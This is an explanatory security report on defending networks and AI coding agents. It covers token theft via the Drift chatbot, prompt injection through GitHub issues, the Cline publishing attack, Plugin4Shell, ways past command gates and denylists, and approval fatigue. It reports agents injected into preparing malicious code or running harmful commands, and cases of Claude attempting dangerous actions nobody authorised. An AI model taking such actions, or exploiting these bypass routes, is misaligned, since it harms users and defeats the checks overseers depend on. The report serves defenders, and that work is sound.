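Instead of exempting trusted tools from checks, defenders can learn what those tools normally do and investigate anything unusual. In the 2024 joint guide on living off the land, CISA calls it a common misconception that a legitimate administration tool is safe to allow everywhere. The guide recommends choosing a small set of these tools, recording their use in detail, and blocking or raising an alert for all others.

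A baseline is a record of normal use. For administrators, it covers which tools and commands they use, when, and on which machines. It can also include the order in which programs usually start. Automated accounts should be easier to describe because they ought to work at predictable times, between known machines and on a limited set of accounts. CISA singles them out because they often have unnecessary privileges and no second login factor.

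For the backup program in the earlier example, the baseline would be nightly copies to one storage server. If the program contacts an unfamiliar internet address or starts a script interpreter, an alert should prompt somebody to find out why. The alert would not depend on recognising a malicious file, so it could work when the file is new or has a valid signature.

An intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete or alter the records on a computer. CISA therefore recommends sending a copy to a separate central system that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. A central system can also keep a longer history than most network devices, which have little storage. Administrators need to check regularly that records still arrive and trigger alerts, because a software update can interrupt either process without warning.

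Intruders may also try to find out what defenders are not recording. By default, every user can read the settings of Sysmon, a widely used Windows monitoring tool. CISA recommends limiting access to such settings and checking for attempts to read them. A list of antivirus exclusions deserves the same protection, since an intruder could use it to decide where to put a file.

### What does monitoring cost?

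Monitoring takes more work, and sometimes more money, than adding an exclusion, which takes minutes. Default settings rarely record enough, many programs' logs need processing before use, and some suppliers charge extra for detailed logs. CISA notes that some attacks are visible only in the logs that cost extra, and urges suppliers to include those logs at every price level.

Staff time is probably the larger expense, since even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm analysts. Suppose an office has 300 computers, and the backup program on each does something unusual but legitimate once a month. That produces ten alerts a day, which take an analyst 100 minutes if each takes ten minutes to check. A new version of the program might behave differently on every computer and cause 300 alerts in a single night. Somebody would then have to decide whether the update was genuine before adding its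 behaviour to the baseline, which is difficult in a supply-chain attack.

Security analysts may not know enough to make that decision. CISA found that they often work separately from the IT staff who use the tools, and that in large organisations an investigation may take several months while the intruder gains more access. Better contact between the two groups would cut false alarms as well, because the IT staff can say which activity they expect. CISA also advises against very broad detection rules and very broad exclusions from them.

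The intrusions and tests behind the guide show how easily attackers can hide when defenders have no baseline, but they are weaker evidence of how many attacks a good baseline would catch. CISA describes the recommendations as "not foolproof".

### What if the intruder is already there?

A baseline records whatever happens on a network, so if monitoring begins after a break-in, the intruder's logins and connections may look normal. This is a realistic worry, as CISA describes an intrusion in which attackers had long-term access, took over a domain controller and lived off the land throughout. A company that built a baseline of how SolarWinds' software behaved during the nine months before anyone discovered the attack could have recorded the malicious version's behaviour as normal.

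Updating the baseline can cause the same problem more slowly. CISA recommends maintaining it continuously, since an old baseline produces false alarms whenever people's work changes. But if the software automatically treats the past 30 days as normal, an intruder's activity becomes part of the baseline after a month without an alarm. Requiring a person to approve baseline changes for the most powerful accounts would slow this down, although the reviewer could still make a mistake.

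Comparing similar computers can reveal an intruder who controls only a few of them, but it won't help if they all received the same malicious update. A freshly installed machine is often a better reference, but it would also be misleading if the installer came from a compromised supplier.

Keeping records longer helps investigators after somebody else discovers an attack. Once they know which addresses or files the attackers used, they can search the old records for them, even if nothing looked unusual at the time. CISA recommends storing records longer and actively searching for intruders who have been present for some time. It also suggests noting which systems investigators have already searched, so that a baseline can start with those systems.

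The best protection against a contaminated baseline is to set some limits according to what a program needs to do, regardless of what it has done before. Database servers and domain controllers, for instance, do not need general internet access. CISA recommends blocking it by default and allowing only essential destinations, which can stop many supply-chain attacks from fetching their next stage. The firewall will then block connections to any intruder's server that is not on the allowed list, even if the compromised program has contacted it every night for months.

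## How do bots and AI agents become routes for attack?

Many companies use automated accounts to copy data between systems, run tests or publish software. These accounts run at any hour with nobody watching and log in with access tokens. A token may stay valid for months, and anyone who steals a copy can usually use it until somebody revokes it.

Automated accounts also escape some of the checks that companies make on people, such as asking them to confirm a login on a phone, which a program can't do. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), old accounts created for programs often have no clear owner and are less likely to require a strong password or a second login factor. Okta sells login systems, so it has an interest in saying this, but CISA found similar weaknesses.

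### How did one chatbot expose hundreds of companies?

Drift is a chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, the online service where they kept their customer records, and Drift held tokens for these connections. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers had access to the GitHub account of Salesloft, the company behind Drift, between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

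*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems, which Google's investigators consider the main purpose of the theft. The attackers didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce, because the tokens were genuine.

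Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google later discovered that the attackers had also used tokens for a separate product, Drift Email, to read messages in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that Drift Email had exposed one of its mailboxes. A customer that checked only its Salesforce connection could have missed an exposed mailbox.

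Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed they were affected, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025). Okta describes all 700 or so as compromised, which goes further than Google did.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that had used Drift to let website visitors contact it, published a detailed account of its losses. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days learning how the account was organised. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had sometimes pasted passwords or keys into those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Salesforce and Salesloft did not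 notify Cloudflare until 23 August, six days after the theft.

A website chatbot may need to record a new enquiry or look up a customer, but it probably doesn't need to export every support case. If the connection had lacked that permission, the thieves would have stolen much less data. Cloudflare now recommends giving outside applications the minimum access they need and restricting the network addresses they can connect from.

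Okta's experience is some evidence that the second measure works. Okta also used Drift, and the attackers tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account. The attempt failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept Drift's connections only from known addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* calls this the most important control in preventing a breach. Comparing Okta with Cloudflare is useful because they had the same supplier and faced the same attackers, although the comparison relies on each company's own report.

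CyberScoop reports that many companies don't restrict addresses this way because the work is manual, often laborious, and requires help from every supplier. According to Okta, Drift had already published its addresses and Salesforce supported the restriction, so the remaining obstacle was probably the work, which grows with every connected application. The restriction might not have blocked requests sent from Drift's own cloud systems, which the attackers had got into, because those requests could have come from an approved address. Okta also suggests tying each token to the program that received it, so that a copy is useless elsewhere.

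In a similar attack that began in late October 2025, attackers compromised another supplier, Gainsight, and used its tokens to enter its customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta says that over 200 organisations were at risk and that the same controls protected Okta itself.

CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account or why it had stored the tokens in Drift's cloud systems. Token storage matters for any automated service because a program that works unattended has to keep its credentials somewhere it can reach. A supplier with hundreds of customers therefore tends to keep hundreds of credentials in one place.

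The attackers took tokens from Drift's AI chatbot and did not need to influence the chatbot itself. Tokens from any other program with the same access would have been just as useful.

### Why does an AI agent's identity say so little about its behaviour?

For most programs, identity is fairly good evidence of behaviour. If a backup program's hash matches the approved version, it contains the approved code, which limits what it will do. An AI agent can have the same software, model and credentials as yesterday and still behave differently today because it has read a different message.

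Microsoft describes how automated jobs on GitHub have changed. They used to follow fixed steps, such as running a set of tests. In jobs with an AI agent, the agent reads bug reports, comments and proposed code, much of it written by strangers, and decides what to do next. Someone without permission to change a project may therefore be able to influence an agent that has it, which makes the agent a potential confused deputy.

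An administrator can limit a script interpreter to approved scripts, but an agent that sorts bug reports from the public has to read messages nobody has approved to be useful.

Defenders can still use an agent's identity to find out which credentials it holds, who runs it and whose access to revoke if something goes wrong. It also helps to know which model the agent uses, because some models resist prompt injection better than others. In late February 2026 an automated attacker called HackerBot-Claw probed GitHub projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and others for weak settings. According to The Hacker News, it tried to manipulate a code reviewer based on Anthropic's model Claude, which detected the attempt and refused.

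A model that refuses most injected instructions is still vulnerable if attackers can keep trying. If it ignores 99% of them and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A hundred strange messages might attract attention on a real project, but the attacker can practise on a private copy first.

Microsoft found injection attempts in public projects that used AI tools from several companies. In one project, a message that looked like an ordinary feature request led an agent to prepare a change containing hidden malicious code. The project was a copy of a well-known documentation project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it to test what worked. A maintainer or another automated process would still have had to accept the change before it could harm anyone.

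### What was wrong with trusting bots?

Anthropic offers a component for GitHub Actions that runs its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent can review proposed code, or sort and label issues, which are the bug reports and requests that people post on a project's page. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually post an issue on a public project.

By default, the agent could change the project's code, its issues and the files that define its automated jobs. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) showed that any account marked as a bot could start the agent, because the software checked permissions only for human users. This was contrary to Anthropic's documentation, which stated that only users who already had permission to change the project could start the agent.

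The exception seems to have been based on the assumption that administrators choose which bots to install. But anyone can create a bot account on GitHub, and a bot can post on public projects whose administrators never installed it. The mark showed only the type of account making the request, but the software treated it as proof that an administrator had approved the account. AppLocker's widest publisher rule has a similar flaw because it accepts any valid signature, whoever the publisher is.

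An outsider could therefore get instructions to an agent meant to work only for trusted people. RyotaK showed that an attacker could take control of the project this way. Anthropic's own project for the component used the same setup, so an attacker could have added malicious code there and reached the projects that depended on it.

RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, demonstrated the attack only in test projects. The Hacker News found no public sign that anyone had used this route against a real target.

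RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing bots by default. Anthropic made further repairs between February and April as RyotaK found ways around some of the earlier ones. RyotaK published the details on 1 June. Anthropic paid RyotaK $4,800 in total, which is not much for a flaw with so many potential victims. RyotaK argues that researchers have too little incentive to look for such flaws.

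Even a correct check on the sender would have left a gap, because the software checked an issue when it was posted and the agent read the text slightly later. In between, someone with permission to edit issues could change the text, and the agent would treat the new version as coming from the trusted author. Saltzer and Schroeder saw this danger in relying on the result of an earlier check. Anthropic's fix ignores any issue or comment edited after the agent has started.

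### How did the Cline attack happen?

RyotaK also found a setting that let anyone on GitHub start the agent without posing as a bot. Anthropic's documentation warned about this setting, but Anthropic used it in its official example for sorting issues. Attackers exploited a similar arrangement at Cline, which makes its own coding agent.

Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that on 21 December 2025 the company set up a job in which Claude sorted incoming issues. Any GitHub user could start the job, and Claude could run shell commands. Cline limited the job's GitHub permissions to reading code and editing issues, but didn't properly separate it from the job that published new versions of Cline's software. The two jobs shared temporary storage, and the second held the publishing credentials.

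The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan made it public on 9 February, 39 days later, and then removed the vulnerable jobs within 30 minutes. It also tried to replace its publishing credentials but deleted the wrong token for npm, the service that distributes its command-line program. A management page showed no active tokens, so Cline thought the replacement was complete.

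On 17 February someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of the program. This version installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent, on users' computers without their consent. It stayed up for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads.

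The attack did little harm only because of what the attacker chose to install. Someone with the same token could have sent malware to the same users. Cline compared its other releases from the period with its source code and found no other unauthorised versions.

Cline concluded that its original setup was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It has since removed its AI issue sorters, stopped its publishing jobs from using shared storage, and stopped using long-lived npm tokens. It now attaches a provenance record to each new version, and when it replaces a credential, it tests that the old one no longer works.

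Removing an agent's shell helps, but the agent may have other tools that reach the same secrets. In a separate laboratory test, Microsoft's researchers used prompt injection to make Claude Code reveal a secret key through its file-reading tool. Anthropic had set up shell commands to run without access to the job's secrets, but the file-reading tool didn't have the same protection. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files six days later.

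Microsoft recommends never combining untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send information out in one AI job. Cline's issue sorter read messages from anyone, had a shell, and provided a way to reach the publishing credentials through the shared storage.

### When does pinning a plugin protect an agent?

People often extend coding agents with plugins from online marketplaces. A plugin can bundle several parts, such as written instructions and scripts. Red Hat (2026) warns that every part has all the user's permissions, and that users approve the installation as a whole, not each part. A malicious update to a plugin could therefore do a lot of damage. Marketplaces can guard against this by pinning each plugin to the commit hash of a reviewed version.

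In September 2026 researchers at the security company AIR showed that four popular coding agents did not enforce these pins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned version but didn't check that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's stored code could make an agent install something else while the agent reported that it had followed the pin. The user didn't have to click on anything. Unlike the Cline attack, this was a demonstration.

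Unlike AOMEI's checksum, the correct hash was out of the attacker's reach because the marketplace kept it. But a pin protects users only if the software rejects code that doesn't match, and these agents never compared the installed code with the hash.

An attacker would first need control of the plugin's repository. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists a dishonest author, a stolen account and a change of owner as possible ways to get it. Pinning is meant to guard against these situations, so the need for control offers little reassurance. AIR also says that earlier takeovers of the repositories behind 925 agent add-ons affected 134,000 agents.

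According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the agent needs only one extra check after the download to fix the flaw, stopping the installation if the code doesn't match the pin. AIR found the flaw in May and told all four companies in June, but their responses differed.

| Agent | Company | Response by late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June |
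| Codex | OpenAI | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR checked on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft | No fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

OpenAI's release notes mentioned the fix, but Anthropic's did not, so a customer who used Anthropic's notes to decide whether to update would have seen no security reason to do so. GitHub's documentation described pinned Copilot plugins as unaffected by later changes to their repositories. A company that relied on this description could have reviewed and pinned every plugin and still been exposed.

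AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and some of its claims are too strong. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but three months earlier RyotaK had described a way to attack projects through Anthropic's GitHub component. AIR's claim that Plugin4Shell affected "millions of agents" refers to agents exposed to the flaw, not agents attacked through it. The flaw is still serious, and the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support AIR's account of it.

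Even when the agent checks the pin, the pin covers only the plugin's stored code. Red Hat points out that a plugin's instructions may call a script, which may contact an outside server. If the server's owner changes its replies, the agent may behave differently even though the plugin's hash has not changed.

### How much responsibility do users share?

People who connect an agent to their systems choose what it can reach, so they are partly responsible for the result. Cloudflare accepted this after the Drift theft, writing "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use". Salesloft lost the tokens, but Okta's experience suggests that customers could have stopped the attackers from using them. The information and the setting they needed were available before the attack.

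Users could do much less about the bot exemption. Anthropic's documentation said that outsiders couldn't start the agent, and few users would have read the source code to check. A cautious team might have limited the damage by narrowing the agent's broad default permissions. But Anthropic had chosen those defaults to simplify setup, and only Anthropic could correct the faulty check for everyone.

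The setting that let anyone start the agent is a harder case, because users were warned. Anthropic's documentation labelled it "RISKY" and said to use it only with "extremely limited permissions". Cline ignored that advice by turning it on and also giving the agent a shell. Cline also left Khan's report unanswered for more than five weeks and then failed to revoke the exposed token. An answer in early January would probably have prevented the attack.

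However, the warning was weaker than it looks. It gave labelling issues as an example of an acceptable use, and according to a note in the official example, the setting was necessary if people outside the project were to post issues. RyotaK objected that even a labelling job could edit or delete other people's issues, and that it held a secret key for Anthropic's service. The agent also posted a summary of its work on a public page, which could reveal secrets. Many projects copied the example. Anthropic's own developers used the same setting in the company's repositories, so it is unreasonable to expect an ordinary user to have understood the danger from the warning alone.

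Microsoft similarly describes AI jobs on GitHub in general as "not necessarily careless" because most include some protection against hostile text. But users can't easily tell how well that protection works. RyotaK had reported about 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system by June 2026, and still advises against letting strangers start the agent, even with narrow permissions.

Users should therefore be held responsible for permissions they knowingly add and warnings they ignore. Cline did both, by adding shell access and ignoring Khan's report. Suppliers should be held responsible for checks that don't work as described and for examples that lead users into danger. Suppliers can also fix such problems far more easily than users can. Correcting an example protects only people who copy it afterwards, but changing the software's default behaviour can also protect those who have already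 copied it. When Anthropic made its component refuse bots by default, projects that followed the component's general version label should have received the fix automatically, unlike those pinned to an older commit.

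## How well do command lists and approval prompts restrain coding agents?

The permission system that RyotaK kept getting past is a command gate, a check that allows each command an AI agent proposes, refuses it, or refers it to a person. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual gate for agents that work through a shell. The gate refuses any command on the denylist, runs any command on the allowlist, and asks the user about the rest.

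When rules conflict, coding agents usually apply the stricter one. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code rule that blocks a command overrides one that requires approval, which overrides one that allows it. OpenAI's Codex follows the same order. This prevents users from accidentally unblocking a command when they add a broad permission.

Users often build the allowlist as they work. When Claude Code shows an approval prompt for a command, it may include an option to skip the prompt in future. Choosing it saves a rule for all later sessions in that project. The rule may cover every command that begins the same way, so a user who has looked at one command may have approved many others.

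### When the gate and the shell disagree

A gate judges a command by its text, before anything runs. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) compared what the gates of eight coding agents approved with what the shell then did. Li left each product's gate unmodified and set up, as closely as the product allowed, a read-only policy that permitted tools for viewing and searching files but prohibited lasting changes. Each test command went through the gate and also ran in a real shell inside an isolated container, where monitoring software recorded which programs started and which files changed. A gate failed if it allowed a command that did something the policy prohibited.

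Li found three kinds of mismatch. Sometimes the gate interprets a command differently from the shell. Shell grammar is complicated, and a gate needs its own software to split a line into separate commands. Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI use the same open-source component for this, and in one situation it treats a second command as part of the first. The gate then never checks the second command, so even a rule that explicitly refuses it has no effect. Li reported the new flaws to the developers on 22 November 2026 and is withholding the details while they work on fixes.

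In other cases, the gate parses the command as the shell does, but the approved tool has side effects. Some tools for viewing, sorting or searching text can also save their output to a file or start another program. A gate that checks only the tool's name allows these uses too. Li collected 55 harmful uses of approved tools from the tools' manuals, and every gate allowed some of them, from 9 in Continue to 47 in Qwen Code.

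In the third kind of mismatch, approving a command removes other protection. Codex can run commands in a sandbox, which limits the files, networks and programs they can reach. Its read-only sandbox alone prevented lasting changes to files in all 55 cases. But when a command matched an allow rule, Codex ran it outside the sandbox, and 39 of the 55 got through. Li confirmed in live runs that the sandbox never started for such commands.

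OpenAI designed Codex so that an allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox without asking, according to *Rules*, part of the product's documentation. OpenAI uses such rules itself for common, harmless commands. They can be useful because some everyday jobs, such as looking up a proposed change on GitHub, need network access that a sandbox may block. But someone who chooses read-only mode and then allows a few viewing tools just to avoid prompts could reasonably expect the sandbox to stay on. The rule over-whitelists those tools because they don't need to leave the sandbox to view a file.

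The table compares the eight gates on three of Li's tests. The first used 405 harmful commands built from combinations of shell grammar, and the last used 161 harmless read-only commands.

| Agent | Harmful grammar tests passed | Harmful uses of approved tools passed, of 55 | Harmless commands not allowed automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 3.7% | 9 | 11.2% |
| Mistral Vibe | 1.5% | 20 | 17.4% |
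| Codex | 3.0% | 39 | 23.0% |
| Gemini CLI | 4.0% | 41 | 3.7% |
| OpenCode | 3.7% | 41 | 2.5% |
| Roo Code | 55.8% | 41 | 2.5% |
| Cline | 44.0% | 44 | Not comparable |
| Qwen Code | 54.6% | 47 | 1.9% |

Five gates handled the grammar tests well, but four of them still let through at least 20 of the 55 harmful uses of approved tools, so reading commands accurately is not enough. Mistral Vibe even has 15 hand-written guards for particular tools. Stopping more harmless commands didn't reliably make a gate safer either. Codex stopped nearly a quarter of them and still let through 39 harmful uses.

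Li chose the 55 cases because they cause harm, so the results don't show how likely an ordinary approved command is to be dangerous. The tests also left out commands that only read confidential files. An attacker may only want to read such files, so the results understate the risk in this respect.

### Did the failures matter in practice?

Li next ran the complete agents with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In seven of the products, Li set up restrictions that should have prevented the harm and ran 33 trials with each model. The prohibited effect still occurred in 32 of the 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of the 33 with DeepSeek. The restrictions blocked plainly forbidden commands in separate control trials, which shows that they were switched on.

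The model sometimes did more to prevent harm than the gate did. In six of the nine trials where DeepSeek caused no harm, it never tried to run a command. Across all 66 trials, a gate only twice blocked the test command as written, both times for the same command in Qwen Code.

Another 13 trials with each model used settings that allowed the harmful action by default. The action occurred in all 13 trials with one model and in 10 with the other. Across both sets of trials, every combination of agent and model produced at least one harmful effect.

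In these trials, Li asked the models directly to run the commands, so the results show that the failures can happen in working products, but not how often a real attacker would succeed. A smaller test was closer to a real attack because it put the instructions in a project file that the agent would read. Each model had nine such trials, using OpenCode and Roo Code. GPT-5.6 Luna caused the intended harm in all nine, and DeepSeek in three.

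Li also counted 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass shell approval. Of these, 113 concerned OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on users' computers, and the other 58 concerned ten mainstream coding agents. Researchers clearly find such flaws often, but the counts are a poor guide to which product is safest, because a product will have more advisories if it gets more scrutiny or its developers disclose more.

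Developers can fix each flaw as it is discovered, but the first kind of mismatch will probably recur as long as the gate and the shell interpret the same text separately. Li's proposed fix, ShellPlan, has the gate execute its own interpretation of the command instead of passing the text to a shell.

### Why do denylists miss so much?

A denylist overrides the allowlist, so it could in principle block dangerous commands that a broad allow rule permits. To test how well this works, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists that developers had published on GitHub for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. One denylist blocked six common commands for displaying a project's settings files, which often contain passwords, but other standard commands could display the same files.

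Chen and Lin had to infer what each developer wanted to prevent. For example, if a list blocked at least one way of deleting a certain file, they assumed the developer wanted to prevent its deletion. A language model then generated other commands that could have the same effect, and software ran each one in a sandbox to check that it worked.

They repeated this for seven operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting and copying files, and changing a file's permissions or owner. Among the lists that tried to block a given operation, the share that missed at least one way of doing it ranged from 69.0% to 98.6%, depending on the operation. Neither figure is a share of all 1,709 lists.

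The number of commands that had to be added to a list also depended on the operation. Lists that tried to stop the agent from reading certain files needed another 217 commands on average, compared with 54 for deletion and three for changing permissions. Completing a list for every operation it tried to block took 180 more commands on average and 603 in the worst case. This average can be lower than the figure for reading because many lists don't try to block reading.

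Developers were more likely to leave out obscure commands and commands that can do several things. The typical command with more than one of the seven abilities got past 664 lists, compared with 281 for the typical command with only one. Chen and Lin suggest that developers deliberately leave versatile commands off their denylists because the agent needs them for harmless work. If so, some gaps are hard to close, because blocking every command that can read a protected file would also take away many of the agent's ordinary tools.

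Chen and Lin's assumption about what developers wanted is probably too strict for some lists. A developer may block the usual delete command only to prevent accidents, without expecting to stop an attacker. Anthropic's documentation describes its own rules similarly, saying that a rule refusing a command covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A short denylist may therefore prevent many of an agent's mistakes but do little against someone who can influence which commands the agent proposes.

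The study underestimates the problem in other ways. The language model can't have generated every alternative command, and the tests left out network operations such as sending files to an outside server.

### Does a 93% approval rate show inattention?

If a command matches neither the denylist nor an allow rule, the gate asks the user to approve it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Chen and Lin conclude from the same figure that asking the user has become little different from allowing the command. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the approval rate at 97%.

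The approval rate alone can't show that users are inattentive. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 70 are harmful or unwanted. A perfectly careful user refuses those 70 and approves the other 93%. A user who never reads the requests and refuses 7% of them at random has the same approval rate but approves about 65 of the 70. If only ten requests were harmful or unwanted, the careful user would approve 99%, more than real users do.

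To tell these users apart, researchers need to know how often people approve definitely dangerous requests, how often they refuse harmless ones, and whether their judgment gets worse as they receive more requests.

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. A lack of dangerous requests can't explain these low rates, because every tester saw one.

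However, the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and developers might be more careful with their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a comparison between different people. Anthropic also used the study to support a new default setting, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and the user sees far fewer requests.

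Anthropic's other comparison is weaker evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its requests to act. People may pay more attention to plans, but a plan also gives them much more to disagree with, and they may reject it because they prefer a different design, not because it is unsafe.

Survey evidence suggests that developers read some permission requests and approve others without checking. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners. About 48% said they read requests carefully, while 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or gain higher privileges.

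Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or other connected services. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were about as likely to approve actions this way as those who didn't. Reviewing the code can't replace checking the actions, because a command may delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

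Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. People who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used them.

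Both surveys recruited volunteers and relied on their own accounts, which probably overstate how carefully they read. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. In most cases where the agent went further than it should have, a person had explicitly approved the action.

Developers probably become inattentive partly because most requests are harmless. Axelsson expected security staff to start ignoring a detector when nearly all its alarms were false, and a developer who has approved 50 harmless requests has a similar reason to stop reading them. A company could get better evidence by inserting fake dangerous requests, which do nothing if approved, at random points in its developers' real work and recording how often they refuse these and ordinary requests.

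### What people do to avoid being asked

The approval rate covers only the requests that users see, and many users have changed their settings to see fewer. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Some of these rules allowed any shell command, and many more allowed a whole script interpreter, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission requests switched off.

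Too many prompts can therefore lead to over-whitelisting. A user who tires of approving small scripts one by one may allow the interpreter that runs them, which also lets dangerous scripts run without approval.

In auto mode, Anthropic's new default, the second model decides whether to allow many of the actions that users would otherwise have to approve. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, and caught 83% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. Anthropic found that in most of the cases it missed, the model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. Auto mode may still be much safer than an inattentive user, but Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

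Auto mode also ignores users' allow rules for interpreters and other programs that can run any code, so those commands still go to the second model. This requires a list of such programs, and Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Chen and Lin found that the list lacked a standard text-processing tool that can run any code.

### Is it enough to tell the model what it may use?

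A developer could also give the model a list of permitted tools and rely on the model to obey it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, May 2026) compared this with enforcing the list outside the model, using 200 tasks designed to tempt a model into using a tool outside its job. In one task, a data-analysis agent received a message from someone who claimed to be the chief financial officer and demanded an urgent refund.

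Each model tried the tasks under three conditions: with no guidance, with instructions that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, and with a separate program that enforced the list. That program showed the model only the permitted tools and checked each request again before carrying it out. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No guidance | List in the instructions | List enforced outside the model |
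|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Written instructions helped all three models, but by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most likely to choose a forbidden tool without guidance, yet it followed the list much better than Qwen. A developer would therefore have to test each model to know how reliably it follows instructions. Developers don't need that test when a program enforces the list, because forbidden tool use is zero if the program refuses to run those tools.

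The percentages for written instructions are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Uppala's test forced the model to choose a tool on every task. In a second experiment, the models could choose no tool, and Uppala gave them 100 requests that the permitted tools couldn't fulfil. With only the written list to guide them, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool in 99% of cases, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. Uppala also tried only one version of the instructions, and none of the three models is among the most capable available. A newer model might follow the instructions much more reliably, but an attacker could still keep trying until it made a mistake.

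Claude Code already enforces its rules outside the model. If a user denies a whole tool, Claude Code doesn't offer it to the model, much as in Uppala's test. This works well for a tool with one narrow job, such as issuing refunds, because removing the tool removes the agent's ability to do that job. The shell is much harder to control this way because it gives access to hundreds of commands, many with several uses. All eight gates Li tested also worked outside the model, and each allowed harmful uses of tools on its allowlist.

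## How can an agent's allowlist limit the damage?

A shell gives an agent far more power than most jobs need, so it helps to allow only what the job requires. For example, an agent might keep a project's dependencies up to date. Dependencies are packages of other people's code that a program relies on, and developers usually download them from a public registry. Every night the agent looks for new versions, reads their release notes, changes the version numbers in the project, runs the project's tests and proposes the change to the developers.

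Suppose the company starts with the easiest policy to write. The agent uses a developer's account and an access token that lasts a year. It may run any shell command, change any file and contact any internet address. Any team member or bot can start it, and it accepts its own changes if the tests pass.

### Narrowing the policy

The company first gives the agent its own account. In *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (Zorz, 2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, says that an agent doing a job for the business should run under its own identity, with permissions for that job. An agent doing a task for one person should also carry that person's identity, and be able to do only what both are allowed to do. Thakker rules out borrowing a person's login, because nobody could then tell the agent's actions from the person's. The dependency agent works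 for the business, so it uses only its own identity. Only the nightly schedule and two named maintainers can start it.

Next, the company replaces the shell with five tools, which look up a package's versions, read its release notes, change its version number and hash, run the tests, and propose the result. Each tool also limits the arguments it accepts. The package must already be a dependency of the project, and the new version must have been public for at least a week unless it fixes a flaw in CISA's catalogue. The editing tool can write only to the two files that list versions and hashes. The agent can no longer accept its own proposals. Thakker recommends the same separation for agents that manage infrastructure, whose proposed changes must go through the same review as a person's.

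The agent may contact only the registry and the company's own repository, not the rest of the site that hosts the repository, where anyone can post material. The rule on package names prevents a request to the registry from carrying stolen data in a made-up name. The tests run in a sandbox with no network connection or credentials.

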